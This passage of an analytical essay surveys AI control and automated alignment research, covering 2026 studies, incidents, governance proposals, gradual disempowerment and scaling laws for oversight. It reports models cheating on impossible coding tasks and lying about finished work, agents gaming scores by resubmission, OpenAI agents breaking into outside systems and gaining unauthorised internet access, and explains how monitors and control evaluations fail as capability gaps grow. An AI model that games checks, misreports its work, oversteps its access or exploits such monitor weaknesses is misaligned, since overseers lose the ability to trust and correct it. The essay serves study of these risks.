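One such study could use physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where researchers can grade the first two levels but not the third. They could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. But a scheming model could do well on the second level in order to earn that trust. Preventing or detecting scheming makes this kind of evidence more reliable, so it is useful even to people whose main worry is slop.

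Reviewers who can judge a human expert's paper may not be able to judge an equally good one by an AI because, as Carlsmith points out, people also consider where the work came from. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove little. Similarly, a reviewer usually knows that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but an AI system that has learned to please reviewers may also have learned their blind spots, even if it intends no harm.

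AI can help people check its work, for instance by splitting a question into smaller ones or debating it in front of them. Carlsmith doubts that such help would let ordinary online workers judge a new result in string theory. However, early alignment research would only have to match the best human work, which should be much easier to judge than work far better than that.

Other sciences face some of the same difficulties, and companies that want AI to design drugs have a strong incentive to solve them. But mistakes in those fields are usually less serious, because researchers can try again.

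In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this worry. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and ask whether people could still end up confident that a dangerous system is safe. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers can't always wait for such a correction, because the event that proves them wrong may be a catastrophe.

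Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system's mistakes could be harder to find than a human researcher's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes may be strange, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. AI systems may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

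Papers that reach the same conclusion can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share an unnoticed assumption because they have the same training and reason in the same ways.

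Models already sometimes cheat or lie when they face tasks they can't do honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having finished the work. The developers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows in advance whether a real research problem has a solution.

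### Ten faults with known tests

Two studies from 2026 tested how far automated research has come, and both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, all of which already had public tests. The faults included deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

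The design made it difficult to earn a high score without a real improvement. Each score was the geometric mean of results on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero, even if it closed half the gap to a perfect score on two others. An ordinary average would have given that method a score of one third. The researchers disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one test for each fault from the agents.

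The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they improved behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through staged conversations.

Twenty-eight human researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults, after working for up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had only one attempt, while the agents learned from the score of each attempt, and the best of about 150 attempts will look better than it is because some of its success is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They find it notable that agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than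 when they chose their own.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what control's proponents hope for. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one common index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least on known faults. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same score, so the score may overstate the underlying improvement.

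One of the checks shows how slop could arise even here. When the agents optimised a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. A laboratory with only that test would have seen the score rise and thought it had fixed the fault. Chen and colleagues could tell that the fault remained only because they had other tests. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, and the faults that matter most in a superintelligence may well be of that kind.

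The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 proposals, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic regards the study as an early sign that automated alignment training could become practical soon, which seems fair for faults that people can already measure.

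### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the model harder work. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

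The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. Without help, the agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own.

The agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon when they met difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. A reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

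Feedback from an AI reviewer didn't fix the agents' papers. The reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the flaws that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, when they needed a better experiment or a fresh start. The reviewer's performance is mildly encouraging for people who hope that AI can check research better than it can do it. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. The reviewer also mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected firmly.

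Kirgis and colleagues admit that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team were already sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The two studies used the same model, so its general ability can't explain why it did well in one and badly in the other. The software around the agents differed, and so did the kind of work they were given. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt and could use it to decide what to keep. The other agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing, when to abandon a plan, and what would count as an answer. Much of the research that would justify trusting a stronger AI requires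 those decisions.

The second study supports Wentworth only in part. A search of the agents' logs found no significant attempt to win approval by cheating, so the papers seem to have failed because of poor judgement, not scheming. But they weren't really slop, because they didn't look right to their reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions. A team reading an AI system's plan for aligning a superintelligence wouldn't have that advantage, and might find an unjustified leap like the one about tables much harder to spot.

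### Research that arrives too late

Even correct alignment research must be ready before the AI it is meant to make safe. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one participant objected that laboratories would use controlled AI to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that making AI safer for a given amount of usefulness still looked like a good bet. Another participant suggested that control might favour alignment, because a scheming model may find safety research easier to sabotage than capabilities research, which has clearer measures of success.

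Those clearer measures also make capabilities research easier to automate. Suppose that building a superintelligence takes 12 years of easily measured work, while aligning it takes 8 years of such work and 4 years of work that needs human judgement. Without AI, the two projects finish together. If AI does the measurable work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, the superintelligence is ready after 1.2 years and the means to align it after 4.8 years. The real difference would be smaller, since capabilities research needs judgement too.

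Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research could come too late, so he thinks holding back capabilities remains extremely important. He adds that the research could help even without finding a solution, by producing evidence that the danger is real. In the example, that evidence would have to persuade every capable developer to wait 3.6 years.

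## What control leaves to developers, governments and markets

Bostrom's question was about humanity, whereas AI control deals only with one developer's models, so it leaves much to institutions. Safeguards around a model cannot make its developer wait. Developers also have to decide what to do with a model they have caught misbehaving. Governments and markets have to deal with the effects of models that never misbehave, and someone has to decide whom those models will serve.

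### Stopping and restarting

Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed that a developer that caught a model scheming would probably stop using it. The incidents of 2026 were less clear-cut than that, but they show how companies behave after a model oversteps its limits.

OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. By late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September a research model gained limited internet access it should not have had. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut them off from the internet, repaired flaws in its defences and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart three weeks later.

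Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before its rival Anthropic went public.

So OpenAI did stop more than once while competing hard for customers, which gives the assumption some support. But neither stop lasted two months, and OpenAI decided when each was over. The changes it reported before resuming training in October were mainly to the models' surroundings, and a change such as cutting off the internet makes a misaligned model less dangerous without making it less misaligned.

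That may be good enough for the models of 2026. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded" in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A model may cheat at a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it ignores obvious limits, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while working on an unrelated goal of its own. If he is right, firmer limits and better training are a sensible response, but if a model is scheming, restarting it mostly gives it another chance to scheme.

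An extension of an earlier example shows how much this matters. A scheming model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe before its developer catches it. After each capture the developer makes changes and restarts, and the changes remove the scheming with probability f. The total probability of a catastrophe, P, then satisfies

P = 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − f) × P.

P is 2.2% if f is 90%, 3.9% if f is 50%, and 17% if f is 10%. If the changes never remove the scheming, a catastrophe is eventually certain. Better safeguards would lower the 2%, while a more capable model would probably raise it. The length of the pause affects P only through what the developer manages to fix.

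Outsiders can't easily tell how much that is. On 22 October METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### A slowdown by choice

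In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted them to slow down before a model forced them to. Employees of frontier laboratories used the same phrase in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Progress did not obviously slow. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge dataset. UA.News' *A six-week pause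 and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, that over 100 more employees would follow, and that smaller research runs were continuing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger does believe that a date moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That reasoning is fair, and the delay was probably real, but the public cannot judge how long it was or how Anthropic used the time.

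Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough either, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everybody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use one internally, report serious incidents, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, although it could use the model for safety work immediately.

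The power to block matters most for AI control, because it would let somebody other than the developer decide what happens after a capture. It is unclear how often regulators would use it, since Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. The 90-day waiting period looks short compared with the delay that might be needed. In the earlier example, alignment research finished 3.6 years after superintelligence became possible, so developers would have to wait for about fifteen such periods. This comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, since the new model could speed up safety research during the wait.

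Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. The promise to stop depends on that view, and the people who would have to give it up run a company whose business is building better models. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would rather take the choice away from companies, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

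The American government had so far preferred persuasion to regulation. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

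CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that officials and the signatories agreed to on 3 December. By the end of the year each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

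Much of this is AI control under another name, though a small organisation began promoting the idea only about three years earlier. But the dates concern who will watch the models and by when, not how a company must respond if its monitors find something. The company also hires the auditor.

Competition makes a strong response harder. Barak warns that a pause on new models could intensify the race if companies kept selling their existing ones, because each would try to win as many customers as possible before the pause ended. A pause could also protect the leading companies. He still wants researchers to study how to verify a pause and governments to keep a pause as an option, and he thinks the best reason for one is to let safety research catch up.

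### Would more accidents help?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that AI control could make a catastrophe more likely by working well on small problems.

1. Governments and the public respond strongly to accidents they can see. Airlines became safe partly because people died in crashes and states then imposed rules on the whole industry.
2. Control prevents many of the accidents that weaker models would cause, or keeps them inside the company.
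3. A company that privately catches a model misbehaving will probably not take drastic action, such as shutting down.
4. The failures that remain will come later, from models that are more capable and better at hiding what they do. Society will then meet a very dangerous model without having learned from less dangerous ones.

Kulveit's example of a useful scare was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which unsettled many people and attracted some admirers who wanted to free it. He thought proper control would have prevented the episode. He also expected accidents of all sizes, so he thought preventing the small and medium ones would remove most of the warnings.

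Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that control was harmful on balance. He replied that it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He asked which accidents would provoke a strong public response and carry little risk of a takeover, but would be prevented by control. The best example he could think of was a weak AI that escapes and causes obvious damage but has almost no chance of getting further. He found this unlikely because he expected an AI that wanted power to avoid conspicuous damage until it had a good chance of winning.

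Greenblatt also pointed to failures that the public would never see. If a model secretly sabotages research inside a company, only the company is in a position to catch it, so less monitoring would not produce a scandal that warned the public. He also suspected that Kulveit's argument would justify too much. If escapes were useful as warnings, people should perhaps also welcome the free release of very capable models to everyone, which Greenblatt thought would kill many people and make slowing down nearly impossible.

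Kulveit distrusted this method of listing possible failures and reasoning from the list. He thought hidden power-seeking was much harder than the visible kind and that even quite clever models would make mistakes. He also questioned who "we" are when we catch a model. A company's safety team may know everything but have little power to act, while the public, which has that power, knows nothing.

Developers could reduce this conflict by reporting the accidents they prevent. Suppose that ten accidents would happen without control, each with an independent 20% chance of provoking a serious public response. The chance of at least one response is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If control prevents nine of the accidents, the one that remains has a 20% chance of provoking a response.

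| What the public learns | Chance of a serious response |
|---|---|
| All ten accidents happen | 89% |
| One accident happens and the company keeps quiet about the other nine | 20% |
| One accident happens and the company reports nine near misses, each with a 5% chance of provoking a response | 50% |
| As above, but monitoring also reveals 20 hidden acts of sabotage, which the company reports with the same effect | 82% |

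The numbers are invented, but in the example each man is right about something. If a company prevents incidents and keeps them secret, most of the warning is lost, as Kulveit feared. Monitoring can replace much of that warning if it also finds things that nobody would otherwise have noticed, as Greenblatt expected, and if the company has to publish them. Amodei's proposed duty to report serious incidents would therefore answer part of Kulveit's objection, provided that a foiled attempt counts as serious. OpenAI's guidelines in September excluded some foiled attempts.

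The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. Greenblatt had not expected publicly visible accidents until it was too late to respond, but the Hugging Face breach was one, and people were evidently still able to respond. An accord, a call for a slowdown from the head of a leading company, and a detailed proposal for legislation all followed within five months. It is hard to know how much of this the breach caused, since Amodei gave the recent speed of AI progress as the first of two reasons for his change of mind. However, the organisations that OpenAI told about its agents found out because the company went looking, and some of them might otherwise never have known.

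Kulveit admits that the public response to an accident could be blunt or misguided, but thinks a blunt response might be good. Barak gives a reason to worry about such a response in one of his scenarios, where people are already angry about lost jobs when terrorists use AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models to laboratories and national security. Rumours about the secret models spread, China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, it will be because of a combination of troubles like these rather than a single cause.

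### A country of obedient machines

Even a perfect response to every model caught misbehaving would not address models that give nobody cause for suspicion. Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues make this case in a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and their own culture without any AI system seeking power.

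If AI control worked perfectly in a country, companies and ministries there would monitor all their models. No model would lie, escape or do anything its operator had forbidden, and no control evaluation would find a problem.

The argument begins with the premise that institutions serve people reasonably well today, but not automatically. In the imaginary country, shops stock what customers want and ministers worry about the next election. The premise requires only that institutions usually leave people fed, free to make some choices and able to correct the worst abuses, though "reasonably well" may sound generous to anyone who has lived under a bad government.

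People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. If wages make up 60% of a country's income, a general strike would stop most of its economy, and a government that ordered the police to fire on the strikers would have to find police willing to do it. Even a dictator has to keep enough people alive, healthy and cooperative to farm, fight and collect taxes.

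The third premise is that this influence shrinks as AI replaces people. For example, if a model does an accountant's job for a tenth of the cost, a firm that keeps its accountants loses customers to one that doesn't. The same thing happens to drivers, lawyers and officials. Twenty years later, wages make up 5% of the country's income and a general strike causes little disruption. Everyone can still vote, but the government gets most of its money from companies that run AI.

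Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and people found better jobs because there was always other work that they did better or more cheaply than machines. Optimists cite this history, but the disagreement is mainly about whether much of that work will remain. Nobody can settle that from past inventions, which replaced only some human abilities. Barak notes that many economists doubt that AI will create a permanent underclass.

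Fourth, institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently. A lender in the imaginary country profits from contracts that customers misunderstand. Its human staff would occasionally feel ashamed and explain the worst clauses. Its models follow the lender's instructions to write whatever legal contract earns the most. They are aligned with their operator, so a monitor that looks for sabotage finds none.

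The fifth premise is that trouble in one institution spreads to the others. When voters demand a law against such contracts, the ministry asks its models for advice and learns that the lenders pay a tenth of all taxes and might move abroad. The lenders' models produce persuasive articles against the law. People discuss the law with AI companions whose makers also depend on the lenders for money. Normally voters could use the state to correct the market, or use their spending to pressure the state, but in this country both depend on the same companies.

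Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that people could eventually become unable to command resources or influence events. They think this could lead to human extinction, because people need land, energy and food that the new economy could use for other purposes.

The citizens are in the same position as the insurance company's directors, who could stop any harmful act but couldn't give their agent a new purpose. The citizens can switch off any model that breaks the rules, but they can't get the country to pursue something else.

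#### Where the argument might fail

The fact that AI systems have owners does not guarantee that people will remain in charge, because owners face the same pressure as everybody else. An owner who insists on understanding each decision will lose business to one who lets the system act on its own, and after a while ownership may mean little more than receiving the profits. Even if owners do keep real control, they may be a small part of the population. The country's other citizens would then have lost their say to the owners instead of to machines, which is a different problem from the one the paper describes but also a worrying one.

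Another reply is that voters would not tolerate a permanent underclass, which Barak thinks could not last in a working democracy. Few American politicians in either party are strict believers in free markets, dislike of AI unites voters across party lines, and economic growth would provide the money for a generous response. This is a strong argument against the scenario in which people become poor while their votes still count, but it is weaker against the later stages, when their votes no longer do.

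Whether votes lose their force depends on how much of that force comes from people's usefulness. The paper argues that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Norway is evidence against this, because it is a healthy democracy despite its large oil income. Pensioners are too, because they do little paid work but are among the voters politicians fear most. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and, like every other democracy so far, it still needs its citizens' work, including in its hospitals, courts and army.

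People might also see what was happening and agree to stop. They could tax AI profits and share out the money, keep AI systems from owning property, or require a person to make important decisions. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest measures like these, along with AI representatives that argue for ordinary people's interests, but admit that nobody has a convincing plan. A country that keeps people in every decision may fall behind one that does not, and a minister who must approve 5,000 decisions a day will soon approve them without reading them. Still, countries enforce expensive rules when they care enough. Many forbid child labour and unlicensed surgery, though both might save money.

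The step from lost influence to extinction is the least certain. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates three ways people can lose power. Domination means somebody holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they can no longer build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

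Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, and found that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. But his terms also apply when no AI seizes power. The citizens of the imaginary country are close to disenfranchisement, and the people who own the companies may dominate them. They aren't yet incapacitated, and many of them may be living very well. The argument leads to extinction only if we also assume that institutions that no longer need people will eventually stop supporting them. That could take a long time, and it might not happen if people had secured firm legal claims to a share of the wealth while they still had the power to.

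### Whose orders?

AI control leaves open whether the developer, or a government that uses its models, deserves the models' obedience. Human organisations have always had a rough safeguard against bad orders, because the people in them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

Suppose that an unlawful plan needs the silent help of 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The plan stays secret with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI replaces 90 of the officials, the probability rises to about 60%. Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is too precise, but a plan that needs fewer people is clearly easier to keep secret.

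Barak warns of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the American tax authority). If a government told these AI agents to pursue its opponents, they would not leak, resign or blow the whistle. He adds that the law does not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance, and that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they should restrain.

One remedy would be to give models the character to refuse. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but expects the method to fail. A model in a secret facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it often can't tell whether its task is part of a plot. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules. Barak doesn't want models to have so much independence anyway. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks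 about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he wouldn't let an AI make such a decision.

AI control favors Barak's position here, whether or not its proponents like the consequences. A monitor that stops a model from leaking secrets will block honest whistleblowing as readily as spying. However, a model can refuse to take part in something without leaking anything, which requires much less independence. Such refusals would sometimes be mistaken, but they would restore a little of what a government loses when it replaces reluctant officials.

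Barak would rely on oversight instead. He argues that courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens should have strong AI of their own, and that an AI monitor could read secret files that no human inspector may see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. It also would not tire of reading, so nobody could hide wrongdoing in a large volume of documents. But the executive holds the files, so this oversight works only while courts and legislators can still insist on access. They would need to secure that access before a government has much reason to refuse.

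The same tension affects decisions about who may use the best models. Restricting access to governments and trusted companies could keep the models from terrorists and hackers, but it could also concentrate power, which is a reason to distribute access widely. Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, and he is wary of reserving advanced AI for a chosen few. He reasons that if safeguards are good enough for a laboratory to let a model help build its successor, the laboratory should be able to make them good enough for the public. He also thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed when a model is used privately than when millions of people use it.

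That argument is strongest for products that a company can monitor and withdraw, and weaker for models that anybody can download, because nobody can take those back. Barak concedes that a billion users create different opportunities for attack than a closed laboratory does. AI control helps with either policy, because monitoring makes a public model safer to offer and a secret model more dependable for the few people who have it.

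Bales remarks in a note that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from a democracy's. He doesn't develop the point, but his definitions suggest why. A dictator's subjects already live under domination, and they still would if an AI system overthrew him, whereas citizens of a democracy would lose power they held. The concept of disenfranchisement captures this difference poorly because it concerns humanity as a species. Humans still shape civilisation in this sense when one person decides everything and nobody else has a say.

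The dictator's subjects could still be worse off after his defeat, because the AI system might treat them worse than he did and could rule for longer than a human lifetime.

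## How far capability can grow before control fails

In the summary of their agenda that Wentworth quotes in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris promise adequate safety measures only for early transformatively useful AI. They never claimed that AI control would work for arbitrarily powerful AI. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris says he thinks control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, although he leaves open what that means.

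Safeguards can reduce the risk from a model without bringing it under control. If they cut the chance that a hostile model causes a catastrophe from 90% to 60%, they are well worth having, but the model is still not under control. Shlegeris could therefore be right about moderately superintelligent models even if control, as he and Greenblatt define it, stops being possible before anyone builds one.

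### Why the capability gap grows

A developer that cannot verify its models' goals can trust a model only if it is too weak to scheme. This limits how capable a trusted model can be. A model that improves past the limit may behave well, but the developer can no longer trust it. The untrusted models that the developer wants to use have no such limit, so the capability gap between them and the humans and trusted models that oversee them grows about as fast as the best models improve.

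Developers can somewhat raise the level of capability at which control fails. They may learn that scheming takes more ability than they had feared, which would let them trust stronger monitors. They can also train a weak model specifically for monitoring, or give it more time and better tools. Each of these narrows the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches, but the gap then grows again as the watched models improve.

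Another option is to have one strong model watch another of equal ability. But the two might cooperate against the developer, and only an overseer the developer already trusts can check that they don't. That check gets harder as the gap in ability between the two models and the overseer grows.

If developers could verify that their strongest model was aligned, they could treat it as trusted. The capability gap between trusted and untrusted models would then be no bigger than the progress from one model to the next, and it would stay that small as long as they could verify each new model.

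In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between what AI can do and society's combined means of understanding, limiting and interrupting it. They point out that a widening gap does not prove control has failed, because safeguards may still have a margin to spare, and that a gap which stays the same may already be unsafe. They also concede that AI's capability and society's means of control have no agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other.

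### Losing the safeguards and losing the tests

Control can end because the safeguards stop holding, or because nobody can tell any more whether they hold.

Suppose a developer's safeguards would hold against this year's model but not next year's, and its human testers are still good enough to discover this. The testers get past the safeguards, and the developer can improve them before deploying the new model. The delay is expensive for the company, but the control evaluation has worked as intended.

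Now suppose the testers have fallen behind the model. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards have a weakness the model would find. Testers as good as the model would discover such a weakness 95% of the time, so if they report nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 5%. If testers who would discover it only 10% of the time give the same report, the chance falls only to about 47%.

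The safeguards might still be sound. A model on an isolated computer may be unable to escape, however clever it is. But even if the model were safe, the developer would be unable to show it, and would have to decide with almost no evidence whether to use the model.

The tests will probably often fail before the controls do, since a physical barrier doesn't get weaker when its inspectors fall behind. That order is worrying because the tests would fail silently, like Christiano's reward button. Developers could get some warning by taking the weaknesses their models have already found and checking what share human testers had found too. If that share keeps falling, a test that finds no weaknesses is weaker evidence each year that the controls work.

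### Contests between unequal players

Chess has the unit of measurement that AI oversight lacks. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the weaker player is d points behind, that player's chance of winning (ignoring draws) is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

The weaker player's chance of winning is 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800 points. Every further 400 points divides the weaker player's odds by ten.

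If overseeing a model were like playing chess against it, a steadily widening skill gap would end control fairly quickly. Suppose a monitor and a model start with equal Elo ratings, the model gains 100 points a year, and the monitor cannot improve. The monitor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24% after two years, 9% after four and 1% after eight. If the monitor gains 50 points a year, the same decline takes twice as long.

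In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured something like this decline by having language models of different abilities play four games, in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the players is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which of them is right.
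- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from an imaginary company, while a third model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They then compared both ratings with the model's general rating in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, to see how much general ability helps in each role.

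"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall further against still stronger opponents. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

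Three of the four estimates are close to the 9% that chess players would get, but this is partly a coincidence, because the games differ a lot in how much ability helps each side. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better than less capable ones. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, because more capable models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. They were no better at hiding it, and inspectors caught working flaws about as often as before.

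### Choosing the game

Unlike a chess player, who accepts the same rules as the opponent, a developer decides what a model can see, what it can do and how much time it has. The developer can therefore choose a setting in which a weaker overseer has the advantage.

One extreme case is a counting game that Engels and colleagues used as a warm-up. The players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can say 1, and then reach 6, 11, 16 and 21 whatever the opponent does. A child who has memorised these five numbers and moves first will beat a superintelligence every time. Among the language models, too, greater general ability did not improve play once a model had found the best strategy.

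Most of a developer's advantages will be less complete than this. They might give the overseer the equivalent of a head start or make extra ability less useful. The table applies the Elo formula to both kinds of advantage, with invented numbers. In the last column, a gap of 400 points in general ability counts for only 100 points in the game.

| Gap in general ability | Overseer's chance with no advantage | With a head start of 400 points | With the head start, and ability counting for a quarter as much |
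|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 400 | 9% | 50% | 85% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 76% |
| 1,600 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

A head start delays the decline by a fixed amount. Making ability count for less slows the decline, so it helps more in the long run. Engels and colleagues likewise recommend settings where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the opponent does.

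The overseer can also close a large capability gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and their percentages are for the best number of steps in each game. Every step has to succeed, so more steps aren't always better.

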